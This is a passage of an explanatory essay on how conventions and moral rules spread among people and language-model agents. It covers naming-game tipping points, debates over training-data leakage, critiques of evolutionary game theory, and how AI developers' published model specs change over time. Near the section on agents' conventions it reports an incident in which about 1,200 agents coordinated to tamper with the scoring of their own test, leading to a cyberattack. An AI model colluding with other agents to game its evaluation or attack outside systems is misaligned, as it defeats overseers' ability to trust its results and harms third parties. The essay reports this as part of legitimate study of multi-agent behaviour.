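Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with people and found that a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn a convention. Claude's figure is close to this, but the four models' results ranged from 0 to 67 percent, so one of them could be close to the human figure by chance. The Llama 3 figures are also hard to compare with the rest because those agents remembered only three meetings and each figure comes from three runs instead of ten.

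The most surprising result is that Llama 3.1 groups in which every agent remembered only Q moved to M without any committed agents. An agent surrounded by Q players gains 100 points by choosing Q and loses 50 by choosing M, so this shouldn't happen. The players in Gaus's nine-player game would never leave such an agreement. Language models don't reliably choose their best reply, so a convention that is an equilibrium in theory may not last among them.

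In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) later tested twelve smaller models with openly available weights, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Ten of the twelve models usually formed a convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven of them. Two tipped at 20 percent and five at 30 percent or more, all outside the range of 21 to 25 percent that Centola and colleagues observed. In two other models, no minority of up to 40 percent changed the convention.

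Small changes to the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 never formed a convention under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed one in 90 percent of runs when the prompt described the agent in a sentence, and in none when the same description was a table. A tipping point measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model in a product that uses a different prompt.

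### Larger groups and networks

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that a group's preference for one convention can strengthen or weaken as the group grows, in ways that differ between models. Live models are too expensive to run in very large groups, so *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used records of how four models choose after each possible history. Simulated agents that followed these records could play in groups of 1,000 to 100,000. The models were Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4, so the study doesn't cover the leading models of 2026 either.

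The agents chose one word from a socially loaded pair, such as "he" and "she". In some groups, any two agents could meet, while in others, agents met only their fixed neighbors. Some of these fixed networks gave every agent four neighbors. In others the number varied, and some agents had dozens.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. But GPT-4o groups of 100,000 always settled on "she" when anyone could meet anyone and always on "he" when each agent had four neighbors. An agent that settles on "he" has matched a word, not adopted a view about men and women. Still, the result shows that two groups of identical agents with identical incentives can reliably reach opposite conventions because their networks differ in which agents can meet.

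Three of the four models reached agreement fastest when any agent could meet any other, and slowest when each agent had four neighbors. With four neighbors, QwQ-32B took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as with unrestricted meetings, depending on the words. With 16 neighbors, it took at most 1.8 times as long, so a moderate number of connections removes most of the delay.

For most models, however, established conventions were easier to overturn on networks. The likely reason is the same as on Ellison's ring, where a few agents could make up a large share of another agent's neighbors even if they were rare in the whole population.

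The share of committed agents needed depended heavily on their position in the network, because hubs take part in far more meetings. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share was 3 percent when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent when Passaro and colleagues placed them at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest connections. A system in which one coordinating agent talks to hundreds of others may therefore be much easier to subvert than experiments with fully mixed groups suggest.

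### Recalled or worked out

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing patterns from that text. They described the naming game to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, but fewer, predicted that all the players would settle on one option. An agent that reproduces the expected ending from its training data and one that adapts to its partners could produce the same results.

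Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models incorrectly describe the game they are supposed to be recalling. Every model they asked described a game with a single partner. The advice to stick with the first success suits two players, but in a larger group it would leave different pairs committed to different letters.

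A more flexible version of the advice would also fail. Agents would keep their letter after a match and take their partner's letter after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 nearly always does in its second meeting. When a Q player met an M player, they would swap letters, as Ana and Ben did when both revised at once, and the group would have as many of each letter as before. The group can agree only if agents also use their longer histories, for example by choosing the letter they have seen most often. But a model could either work out that rule or remember it, so this argument doesn't show where the rule came from.

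Flint Ashery and colleagues also point to the committed minorities. If a model were only reproducing a story about agreement from its training text, we wouldn't expect it to abandon a convention everyone already followed. Such a story also wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups drop Q on their own. These results are good evidence that agents respond to what happens in the game, but they don't rule out that training text also influences how they respond.

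How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. A developer that wants to predict its agents' conventions needs to know how the agents respond, regardless of where they learned to respond that way. The problem is more serious for a social scientist who wants to know how conventions arise without prior knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg note that research influences people as well, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

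Bin Tareaf tested the objection more directly. In the first version of the experiment, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. Six models had reached a convention by 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five for which the full record survived, agents matched on the first name in the list from the first meeting, so they seemed to have nothing to negotiate.

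Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The same five models now needed 75 to 129 meetings but settled on the same name as before. Without a shared list, the agents had to adjust to each other, though they also shared a preference for a particular name. Every model that reached agreement still did so faster than simple agents with no preferred name, which needed a median of 2,076 meetings.

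Another test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar behavior is no longer rewarded. Bin Tareaf reports that agents still formed conventions when the game rewarded them for choosing different names, and interprets this as robustness. But the agents could equally have been ignoring the payoffs, which would support Barrie and Törnberg.

A bargaining game gives clearer results. One player offers the other part of 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, normally neither gets anything. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting was worth 40 points. Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason step by step, then rejected nearly all offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned more points. Its cutoff roughly matches the level at which people tend to reject offers as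 unfair, so its choices look much more like recall than calculation.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, or controlling the training data. Researchers might also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes the experiment. None of these methods has yet settled the question for the naming game.

### Groups made of copies

Copies of one model can agree without evolving a convention, even if their training data didn't describe the experiment. If each copy picks A 90 percent of the time, two copies that have never interacted will match at least 81 percent of the time because they share the same initial preference. Testing 24 copies may then provide little more evidence than asking one agent 24 times.

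A group that mixed models with different favorites would be a stronger test, because agents would have to give up their first choices to agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues proposed such groups as future work, but more recent studies still mostly use one model at a time. *Indirect tipping* (2026), for example, tests four open-weight models on how groups change conventions, but fills each group with copies of a single model, so its results can't show what happens when agents from different developers have to agree.

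### Cooperation and morality over generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes gave agents a moral choice about whether to give up some of their resources so that another agent received twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had treated others. After each generation, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old.

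In simulations by Vallinder and Hughes, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more through cooperation than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Letting agents pay to punish others raised the Claude groups' earnings further but didn't help the other two models. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so chance events early in a run may have mattered. Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell agents how generous to be, but they did build in the process that passed on successful strategies.

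In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) built much more into the prompt. Their agents live in a prehistoric society where they gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob and fight. Each lives until it runs out of health points or reaches a maximum age, and it can have children if it is old and healthy enough. The prompt assigns each agent one of four moral types.

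| Type | Whom the agent helps |
|---|---|
| Universal | Anyone, even those who exploit it |
| Reciprocal | Anyone who treats others well in return |
| Kin-focused | Relatives only |
| Selfish | Nobody, including its own children |

Across 20 runs in four settings, universal and reciprocal agents survived most reliably and selfish agents did badly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to cooperation. They also found that judging other agents' morality was a burden, and that selfish agents tended to eliminate themselves as a group.

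Part of the result follows from the setup. Children start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, but selfish parents never provide any. Selfish families would therefore struggle even if no other agent retaliated against them. Before acting, each agent checks whether its plan fits its assigned type, so a selfish agent can't learn from experience to be kinder. Children inherit their parents' type exactly, and no new types can appear.

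Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents are following instructions, and they treat only the success or failure of each type in the population as a finding. This distinction is fair, and it makes the experiment closer to Axelrod's ecological tournament, in which fixed strategies compete, than to the naming game, in which agents change their behavior. The experiment tests which moral types survive under these conditions, but it doesn't show how language models would acquire one.

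### Agents' conventions and people's rules

Suppose AI agents often ask each other for opinions on political questions, and after many exchanges they all follow R1 and decline to answer. They might have settled on R1 for the same reason the Llama groups settled on M, a slight bias in how one model responds to failure. In that case, Ana's and Ben's reasons for preferring R1 or R2 would have played no part. In the naming game, agents earn 100 points for a match whichever letter they choose, and nobody outside the game is better or worse off. To represent the public's problem, an experiment would need people, or agents standing for them, who rank the rules differently and might find some rules unacceptable.

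Agents can also coordinate on something people plainly don't want. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organized joint projects to tamper with the scoring of their own test, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The experiments are more useful once people have chosen a rule. A developer might adopt R2, test its assistant in thousands of separate conversations and find that it complies every time. Groups of assistants might still abandon the rule, just as Llama 3.1 agents looked neutral when tested alone but abandoned Q as a group. The comparison is imperfect because those agents had only their memories to keep them using Q, and an explicit instruction might be more effective. Testing groups of agents under the instruction would show whether it is, and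 Flint Ashery and colleagues recommend group tests for alignment in general.

Bin Tareaf's other experiments suggest that language models would be poor substitutes for the public in choosing between R1 and R2. In a game about contributing to a common fund, eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the last. People's contributions usually decline, while those of most models rose or stayed the same. When agents could punish each other, contributions fell in four of nine models, whereas punishment tends to raise people's contributions. These models resembled people least in how they responded to each other over many rounds, which is what rule evolution depends on. The models tested were small, however, and larger ones may do better.

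## What a simulation can explain and justify

Bin Tareaf could compare language models with people because researchers had already run the same games with human players. Nobody has a comparable record of how a society came to share a moral rule, so a simulation of that process may look realistic and still be wrong about any actual society. Even an accurate simulation wouldn't show that the rule was worth having.

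### Three claims

Suppose a modeler starts a simulation with a population divided between two rules, R1 (give no political opinions) and R2 (give political opinions on request, labeled as opinions). After some rounds, everyone follows R1. She could claim that people can come to share R1 just by adjusting to one another. If people in the real world already share R1, she could claim that this is how it happened. She could also claim that R1 is a good rule.

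One run with believable assumptions is enough to show that an outcome is possible, which is useful against someone who says it can't happen. For example, anyone who thinks that nine people with very different values could never agree without a vote has to explain what is wrong with Gaus's nine-player game. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a modeler can get nearly any result by adjusting the starting conditions and the way strategies spread. A possible outcome is therefore of little interest if it requires strange assumptions.

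To show how an outcome came about, a modeler also needs historical evidence. Veit's *Modeling Morality* gives an example from Rosenberg and Linquist. Some modelers explain human cooperation with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Rosenberg and Linquist point to evidence that hunting big game brought in less food than gathering, so our ancestors probably didn't face these payoffs. They suggest that people first cooperated in caring for children, which fits the same mathematics. Since both accounts fit the game, deciding between them takes other evidence, which archaeology and anthropology might provide.

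The same problem would arise if every school in a country ended up using R1, since either a cascade or a new law could have produced that outcome. In a cascade like the one in the nine-player game, people with weaker preferences switch first. A law would probably make everyone switch at about the same time, whatever their preferences. Records of when each school switched could therefore support the cascade explanation.

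The encyclopedia also raises the question of what a model adds once researchers have found the real starting conditions and learned how behavior spread. We also don't usually need a model to see that a norm has lasted, since we can look at the record. These are serious objections to models of prehistory, but they matter less for AI rules, because those rules have hardly any record yet and people mostly want to know what will happen next.

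The claim that R1 is good needs a moral premise as well as evidence, and no number of runs can supply one.

### What the critics say is missing

Skyrms suggested that his work on dividing a cake might begin to explain the origin of our concept of justice. D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, objects that evolutionary accounts tend to say very little about what morality is. The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised a similar objection. As Volkov presents it, their argument is roughly this:

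1. Being moral takes more than behaving in a certain way. Bees make sacrifices for each other, but presumably they aren't moral.
2. Human morality also involves feelings such as guilt, systems of punishment, and concepts people use to judge each other's conduct.
3. Skyrms's agents have only a demand for cake and a way of changing it.
4. The model may therefore explain why people divide things equally, but not why they think an unequal division is unjust.

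D'Arms adds that the model makes guilt look unnecessary. An agent who demands too much loses slices, and that alone changes its behavior. Since guilt does help to sustain real moral norms, he concludes that the model is wrong about morality as well as incomplete. This conclusion seems too strong, because the model shows only that a population can do without guilt if its members reliably copy successful strategies. Outside the model, someone who cheats a stranger once may never lose anything by it, so guilt could still matter. But the numbered argument doesn't depend on his point about guilt.

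D'Arms leaves modelers a way out. They can adopt an account of morality based on sanctions and build a model that fits it, or they can defend a different account. J. McKenzie Alexander, who worked on the cake game with Skyrms, was more pessimistic in a 2007 book. He distinguished people who conform "thinly" to morality, by doing the right thing, from those who conform "thickly", by doing it with enough of the right beliefs, intentions and desires. His argument has three premises:

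1. An evolutionary model shows how common each strategy is and how agents change strategies.
2. Agents with no moral motives could follow the same strategies for other reasons.
3. Adding a variable for a psychological state, such as a desire to punish, only makes the strategies more complicated, so agents without moral motives could follow those too.

Volkov concludes that an evolutionary model can't by itself show why people punish. He imagines people who start each day by reciting instructions to punish anyone who doesn't share evenly, and to stop sharing if those around them have stopped and are doing better. These people behave as we do, but only because the instructions serve their interests. An evolutionary model would describe them and us equally well.

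### Volkov's model of anger

Volkov replies by choosing one account of morality to model, emotionism, which holds that moral concepts are essentially connected to emotions. He treats an emotion as something with a typical trigger and a typical effect on what people are inclined to do. Unfair treatment, for example, triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender even when they lose something by doing so. People don't always act on these inclinations. Volkov imagines citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbors. They do it, but they feel terrible and want to stop, so we would still call them moral.

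His model has 200 agents in a network who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors. Some feel anger and the rest don't. In one setting, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 1. An angry agent who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point in distress. She may then punish him, which lowers his payoff by 2. She gains 2 points of satisfaction from punishing and loses half a point for the effort. Defecting against her therefore earns less on average than cooperating if she punishes more than half the time.

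Agents can change their strategy and, less often, gain or lose the capacity for anger. Volkov ran each setting 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. In the setting above, cooperators with and without anger coexisted. In another, some agents who felt anger defected and still survived. By his definition, a population in which everyone feels anger is moral even if some members defect, while a population of cooperators isn't fully moral if some of them don't feel anger.

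This largely answers the complaint that modelers never define morality, since Volkov says what he means by it and represents it with a particular part of the model. But the agents have no concepts or principles for judging conduct, which Kitcher also wanted explained. They can be angry at a defector without thinking that he did wrong. Volkov admits that emotions don't exactly separate moral matters from other ones, since someone who trips in front of a crush may feel intense shame without having a moral problem.

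Volkov's answer to Alexander is weaker. He argues that if we interpret his agents as mere followers of instructions, the anger in the model corresponds to nothing. He grants that a psychopath might imitate an angry person's decisions, but thinks this interpretation will seem less natural as models become more detailed. Detail alone can't settle the matter, because a modeler can add any number of variables that correspond to nothing in people. We would need evidence that real anger has the triggers and effects that the model gives it. Alexander thought game theory could help explain morality if combined with psychology, so Volkov's program may be closer to his view than it first appears.

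Volkov wants to explain how motives that often harm the people who have them could persist. In the model, an angry cooperator who punishes a defector ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 for a cooperator who feels nothing. But her total includes 2 points for satisfaction and a deduction for distress. Without these feelings, she has only 0.5. Volkov's description suggests that agents compare the totals that include feelings when they gain or lose the capacity for anger. If so, anger spreads partly because the model counts the pleasure of revenge as success, and Volkov hasn't explained how anger could persist when it harms the people who feel it.

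Volkov offers the model as a counterexample to the claim that no evolutionary model could represent an interesting conception of morality. He calls it "woefully bad" as a serious description of anger and sets aside questions of robustness. A rough model may be enough for a counterexample, but it is not evidence about how human anger evolved.

### Robustness and calibration

A result is robust if it holds when the model's assumptions change, and a model is calibrated if its parameters come from real-world measurements. Levy, in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* (2011), argues that models of justice meet neither standard because they assume that people learn by adopting whatever behavior benefits them. Modelers could defend this assumption by showing that people do learn morality this way or that the result would be the same if they didn't. Levy knew of no one who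 had done either.

He thinks both defenses would probably fail. Children learn much of their morality from their parents, and anthropologists find that people in traditional communities watch their elders especially closely. People also tend to do what is common. They can learn in all these ways without noticing which behavior brings the best results.

In the cake game, the outcome can depend heavily on how agents choose their demands. Suppose 25 percent of a population demands three slices out of ten, 35 percent demands five and 40 percent demands seven. Under the replicator dynamics, those who demand seven begin with the lowest average payoff, 1.75 slices, and those who demand five eventually take over. But if everyone copies the most common demand, everyone demands seven in the next round and nobody gets any cake. They keep demanding seven because it is still the most common demand.

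Adding more models doesn't help if they all share the doubtful assumption. Veit counts twenty models in Alexander's book, which apply five kinds of population structure to four aspects of morality. This is good evidence that population structure matters. But Levy points out that agents still copy success in the book's versions of the cake game, even though the networks and ways of imitating vary. He says such variations bring "internal progress", a better understanding of the model, which is easy to mistake for progress in understanding the world.

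D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, add that a model should be representative, meaning that people must often have faced the situation it describes. Few people have ever had to submit demands for cake to a referee who eats it if they ask for too much. D'Arms and colleagues accept that the game might represent more ordinary disputes, such as an argument over food that spoils before it is settled. But the people in these disputes usually know each other, so partners needn't meet at random. A greedy person would look for a modest partner and get seven slices, whereas Skyrms's strongest results require people to meet others who make the same demand more often than they would by chance. D'Arms and colleagues found that his account holds under some changes of this sort but not others.

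A result that isn't robust may still be true, but the modeler has learned which assumption it depends on, and somebody now has to measure whether that assumption holds. Axelrod's metanorm, for example, lasted or collapsed depending on the payoffs and the method of selection. If nobody has measured a parameter, the modeler can say only what would happen if the assumed value were right. Measurement matters less when the outcome is the same for every plausible value, but it matters a great deal in the nine-player game, where a survey that put F's threshold five points too high would lead the modeler to wrongly predict a permanent split.

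Defenders of simple models reply that every model leaves things out. In a response to critics of an earlier book, Gaus writes that modelers leave out some features to understand others, and that the omitted features may be just as important in another context. Spiekermann (2008), in *Norms and Games*, also prefers highly idealized models in social science to ones that reproduce reality closely. Veit draws on the economist Robert Sugden, who compares models to imaginary worlds that could have been real. Sugden thinks that if copying produces fair sharing in a believable model, and real people copy each other and share fairly, we have some reason to believe that copying causes fair sharing in real life too.

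This reply is a convincing defense of building simple models. It is weaker as an argument about causes, because laws, parents and religious teaching can also produce fair sharing. Levy agrees that modelers should start simple, but says they should then be modest about what they have explained so far.

### When the rule is a written sentence

The first criticism, that modelers don't say what they are explaining, is easier to answer for AI rules than for morality in general. R1 is a written instruction, and a researcher can test whether an assistant follows it by asking political questions. Although some cases will be hard to judge, such as an assistant that gives no opinion but chooses facts that favor one side, R1 is still much easier to define than justice.

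Alexander's criticism still applies to the people who enforce the rule. Suppose two users complain whenever an assistant gives a political opinion they dislike. One finds it irritating, while the other thinks assistants should not give opinions at all. A model that counts complaints would treat them alike. A researcher could tell them apart by having the assistant give an opinion both users share, because only the second would still object. If most people resembled the first user, R1 might be common even though few people regarded it as binding. A modeler could represent the difference much as Volkov represents anger, but would have to learn from real users how common each attitude is.

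Calibration should also be easier than in models of prehistory, because researchers can question the people they are modelling. A survey could measure how strongly people prefer R1 to R2, and an experiment could test whether they change their minds because of what most people do, what an expert recommends or what works well for them.

### Winning and being justified

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulations and R1 wins 900 of them. The developer then announces that it will adopt R1 because the public would have chosen it. Ben, who prefers R2, could accept these results and still ask why they are a reason for him to prefer R1.

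An argument for what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection that modelers introduce such premises without acknowledging them, and replies that evolutionary game theory has an explicit one, the assumption that agents act to further their own interests as well as they can. With that premise, a model could show that Ben has reason to follow R1 once nearly everyone else does. But it wouldn't show that he should want everyone to follow it, and the 900 runs haven't yet led anyone in the real world to adopt R1.

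A rule's success in the model doesn't show that the rule is good either. The cake game can end in a wasteful mix of greedy and modest demands, and a coin toss can decide Gaus's game. If R1 wins 900 times out of 1,000, this may only mean that the modeler started most runs with more people following R1.

The developer might reply that it is only predicting what the public will do. That could be a sensible way to plan a product, but users tend to expect whatever their assistants already do, so releasing R1 would help make the prediction come true.

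For Gaus, a rule is justified only if every candidate was already acceptable to everyone and real people converge on that rule. Winning in a simulation isn't enough, because a simulated population gives nobody any expectations about their neighbors. His argument also depends on the moral claim that convergence can settle the matter when all the candidates are acceptable, a claim that philosophers and player I could dispute.

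A simulation can't show which rules are eligible. Suppose a modeler adds a rule that lets assistants present their makers' politics as neutral fact. If the agents copy whatever is common and most of them start with this rule, it will win, as any other rule would, even if many real people would rather have no rule at all, which someone can find out only by asking them.

But simulations can give reasons against a rule. Spiekermann starts from the principle that people can't have a duty to do the impossible, and uses game theory and simulations to study which norms are feasible. In his view, a norm is feasible only if a group can enforce it without putting those who comply at a disadvantage. A ban on all subtle political slant might fail this test if users can't detect slant and honest developers lose customers to dishonest ones. But a rule that fails in one simulation may still be feasible.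 If the simulation has no auditors or regulators, the modeler should add them before concluding that nobody could enforce the ban.

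## Diversity, speed and stability in the choice of AI rules

The models described so far produce different results for diversity, speed and stability, largely because their agents and update rules differ. The table compares the models.

| Model | Agents | Update rule | Diversity | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaus's nine-player game and later models | People with fixed values | Best reply to what the others just did | Varied thresholds can carry a cascade to the end, but polarization stops it | Nine players agree in round four | Nobody gains by leaving a shared rule alone |
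| Helbing and colleagues | Two camps on a grid | Copy a nearby agent of the same camp that earned more | A 60–40 population stays divided | Local agreement first, a common norm much later if at all | An unpopular norm can last |
| Muldoon and colleagues' ovation | A theater audience | More likely to stand as more people stand | Made little difference | About 20 rounds in one setting, 59 with a narrow view | Permanent, because nobody can sit down again |
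| Muldoon and colleagues' search for rules | People looking for patterns | Bayes' rule | Not tested | Early adopters have great influence | Old expectations take long to reverse |
| Axelrod's tournaments | Computer programs | Higher scorers become more common | One extra entrant can change the winner | Cooperation fell for 10 to 20 generations, then recovered | Depends on mistakes and on who else is playing |
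| Axelrod's metanorms game | Twenty agents that break or enforce a norm | Higher scorers leave more copies | Frequent mutation helps the norm last | In place by generation 100 | Usually collapses in far longer runs |
| Conventions with mistakes | Members of a group or network | Best reply, with occasional errors | The majority's rule usually prevails | A wait of 5 rounds on a ring of 100, or 10²⁵ if everyone sees everyone | Depends on how many errors it takes to leave |
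| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Copies of one language model | A prompt plus whatever the model learned in training | Groups agreed without it | About 15 rounds for three of four models | Committed minorities of 0 to 67 percent overturned a convention |

No agent in the table is like a large AI developer, which serves a big part of the public by itself and changes its rules after meetings and drafts.

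### The rules developers publish

A handful of companies write the rules for the assistants most people use. Their exact shares are hard to state because many people use several assistants, and others use a model only through another company's product. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a model spec, a document describing how a developer intends its models to behave. Google DeepMind once wrote rules for a system called Sparrow, but Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply. Outsiders mostly have to infer other developers' rules from how their models behave.

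OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and app developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Objectivity is one of the firmer defaults, which only an explicit instruction changes. OpenAI reorganized the whole document on October 29, 2026, but kept this arrangement. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it predicts they would like it. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat should get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he asks for a partisan reading.

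This is closest to R3, under which an assistant sets out the arguments on each side but gives no view of its own. A user who asks for a conservative reading gets one, but the user has chosen that perspective, whereas under R2 the assistant would give its own. A model with only R1 and R2 would therefore leave out the rule that one of the largest developers seems to have chosen.

*Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution applies to the models that anyone can use. Anthropic also has some specialized models that don't fully fit it, so even a single developer may need more than one set of rules.

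### Whether the rules are becoming more alike

Both companies have given up copyright in their documents, so rivals are free to copy them. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI invites other developers to adapt the Model Spec. If imitation were as easy as in most of the models in the table, the two documents should be growing more similar.

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches are converging. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October 2026 reorganization of OpenAI's spec as echoing Anthropic's approach, since both companies now build on stated values. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the contrast with Anthropic had, if anything, widened. OpenAI still writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.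 OpenAI also removed whole sections that told its models to love humanity and be curious. It writes its spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude.

Models can behave alike even if their developers' documents differ, so researchers also compare the models directly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found partial similarity among models. In the naming game, three of Flint Ashery and colleagues' four models formed conventions at about the same speed but favored different letters. (Two of those three came from Meta, so this is weak evidence about different developers.) Both studies suggest that models with similar abilities can still have different norms. Neither measured political opinions, so a modeler who wants to know whether two assistants both follow R1 will have to ask them political questions.

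### How often the rules change

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18, 2026. The reorganization in October 2026 brings the total to five updates in 412 days. The gaps between updates ranged from 45 to 243 days and averaged 103. OpenAI no longer announces every change in a blog post, so there may have been smaller ones too.

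Most of these updates dealt with other matters, such as mental health, teenagers and agents that act on a user's behalf. The rule on political opinions is therefore seriously reconsidered less often than the dates suggest.

Anthropic has made large changes less often. It published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). It did so partly because Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the replacement as a fuller explanation of what the company wants and why.

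That reason has nothing to do with what other developers were doing. OpenAI says it usually revises the Spec in response to public feedback, problems its own staff notice, changes in its policies, and new capabilities or products. Rivals' rules aren't on the list, though they may still have some influence, since a user who complains about ChatGPT may be comparing it with Claude. But in Gaus's game, players change rules only in response to what the others just did. If developers hardly care whether their rules match, they aren't playing a coordination game, and nothing pulls them toward a common rule.

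### How closely models follow the rules

A developer's models may not behave as its written rules intend. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, itself an OpenAI model, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the test, 87 percent.

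Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. Each conversation counts equally, however rare or important the situation is, and the conversations are simple, with nobody trying to trick the model. The older models also had to meet a standard that OpenAI revised after training them. An overall score of 87 percent doesn't mean that a model follows the rule on political opinions 87 percent of the time.

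OpenAI gives several reasons for the shortfall. It tries to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do, so training may lag behind. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behavior, or teach the right behavior in a way that fails in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Chan points out that different developers' tests may not be comparable even when they share a name, so nobody can tell from published scores which company's models follow their rules more closely.

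### Four developers and two rules

An invented example shows what happens when the players in Gaus's game are few and unequal. Developers P, Q, S and T have 48, 22, 15 and 15 percent of all users. A developer's payoff from a rule is the value it places on that rule, by its own standards, times the percentage of users whom the *other* developers serve under the same rule. P starts on R1 and the rest start on R2. The table shows each developer's payoff from each rule if the others keep their starting rules, with the higher payoff in bold.

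| Developer | Users | Values of R1 and R2 | Payoff from R1 | Payoff from R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 48% | 9 and 3 | 9 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 52 = **156** |
| Q | 22% | 5 and 7 | 5 × 48 = **240** | 7 × 30 = 210 |
| S | 15% | 4 and 8 | 4 × 48 = 192 | 8 × 37 = **296** |
| T | 15% | 3 and 9 | 3 × 48 = 144 | 9 × 37 = **333** |

If all four revise at once, P moves to R2 and Q moves to R1. P would now get 9 × 22 = 198 from matching Q's users on R1, but only 3 × 30 = 90 from staying on R2. Q is alone on R1 and would get 7 × 78 = 546 from R2. Both switch back, which restores the starting position, so P and Q swap rules forever while S and T never move.

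Now suppose P never revises. Q still joins R1, which then has 70 percent of users. S compares 4 × 70 = 280 from R1 with 8 × 15 = 120 from R2, and T compares 3 × 70 = 210 with 9 × 15 = 135. Both switch, so everyone ends up on R1.

If the developers revise one at a time, the result depends on whether P or Q revises first. If P does, it joins the others on R2, and no one switches after that. If Q does, R1 wins as before.

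Each would therefore like to convince the other that it will never move. P gives up 156 points a round by holding out, because it has nobody to match. Q gives up only 30, the difference between 240 and 210, so it can hold out longer, even though P has more than twice as many users.

P has this weakness because its payoff leaves out its own users. Gaus's players don't count themselves, since one person can't share a rule alone. But the 48 percent of people who use P's assistant can share expectations with each other, and P may value that. If each developer's own users count as partners, the starting payoffs are as follows.

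| Developer | Payoff from R1 | Payoff from R2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 × 48 = **432** | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Q | 5 × 70 = 350 | 7 × 52 = **364** |
| S | 4 × 63 = 252 | 8 × 52 = **416** |
| T | 3 × 63 = 189 | 9 × 52 = **468** |

Nobody has reason to switch rules, whatever the order of turns, so the split is permanent as long as the market stays the same. But Q prefers R2 by only 14 points. If P won two percentage points of users from S, Q would score R1 at 5 × 72 = 360 and R2 at 7 × 50 = 350. Q would then switch to R1, and S and T would follow. A small change in sales could thus end the split even if arguments about the rules had not.

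A developer might also value agreement among its own users less than agreement with other developers' users. If its own users count 60 percent as much as others, P gets 259 from R1 and 242 from R2, so it keeps R1. Q gets 306 from R1 and 302 from R2, so it switches to R1. Everyone ends on R1, even if all four developers revise at once. The developers' opinions are the same in every version, but they swap rules forever when their own users count for nothing, agree when they count for 60 percent, and stay divided when they count fully. To predict the outcome, a modeler would have to know what a company gains from a shared rule at least as well as which rule it prefers.

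### Diversity

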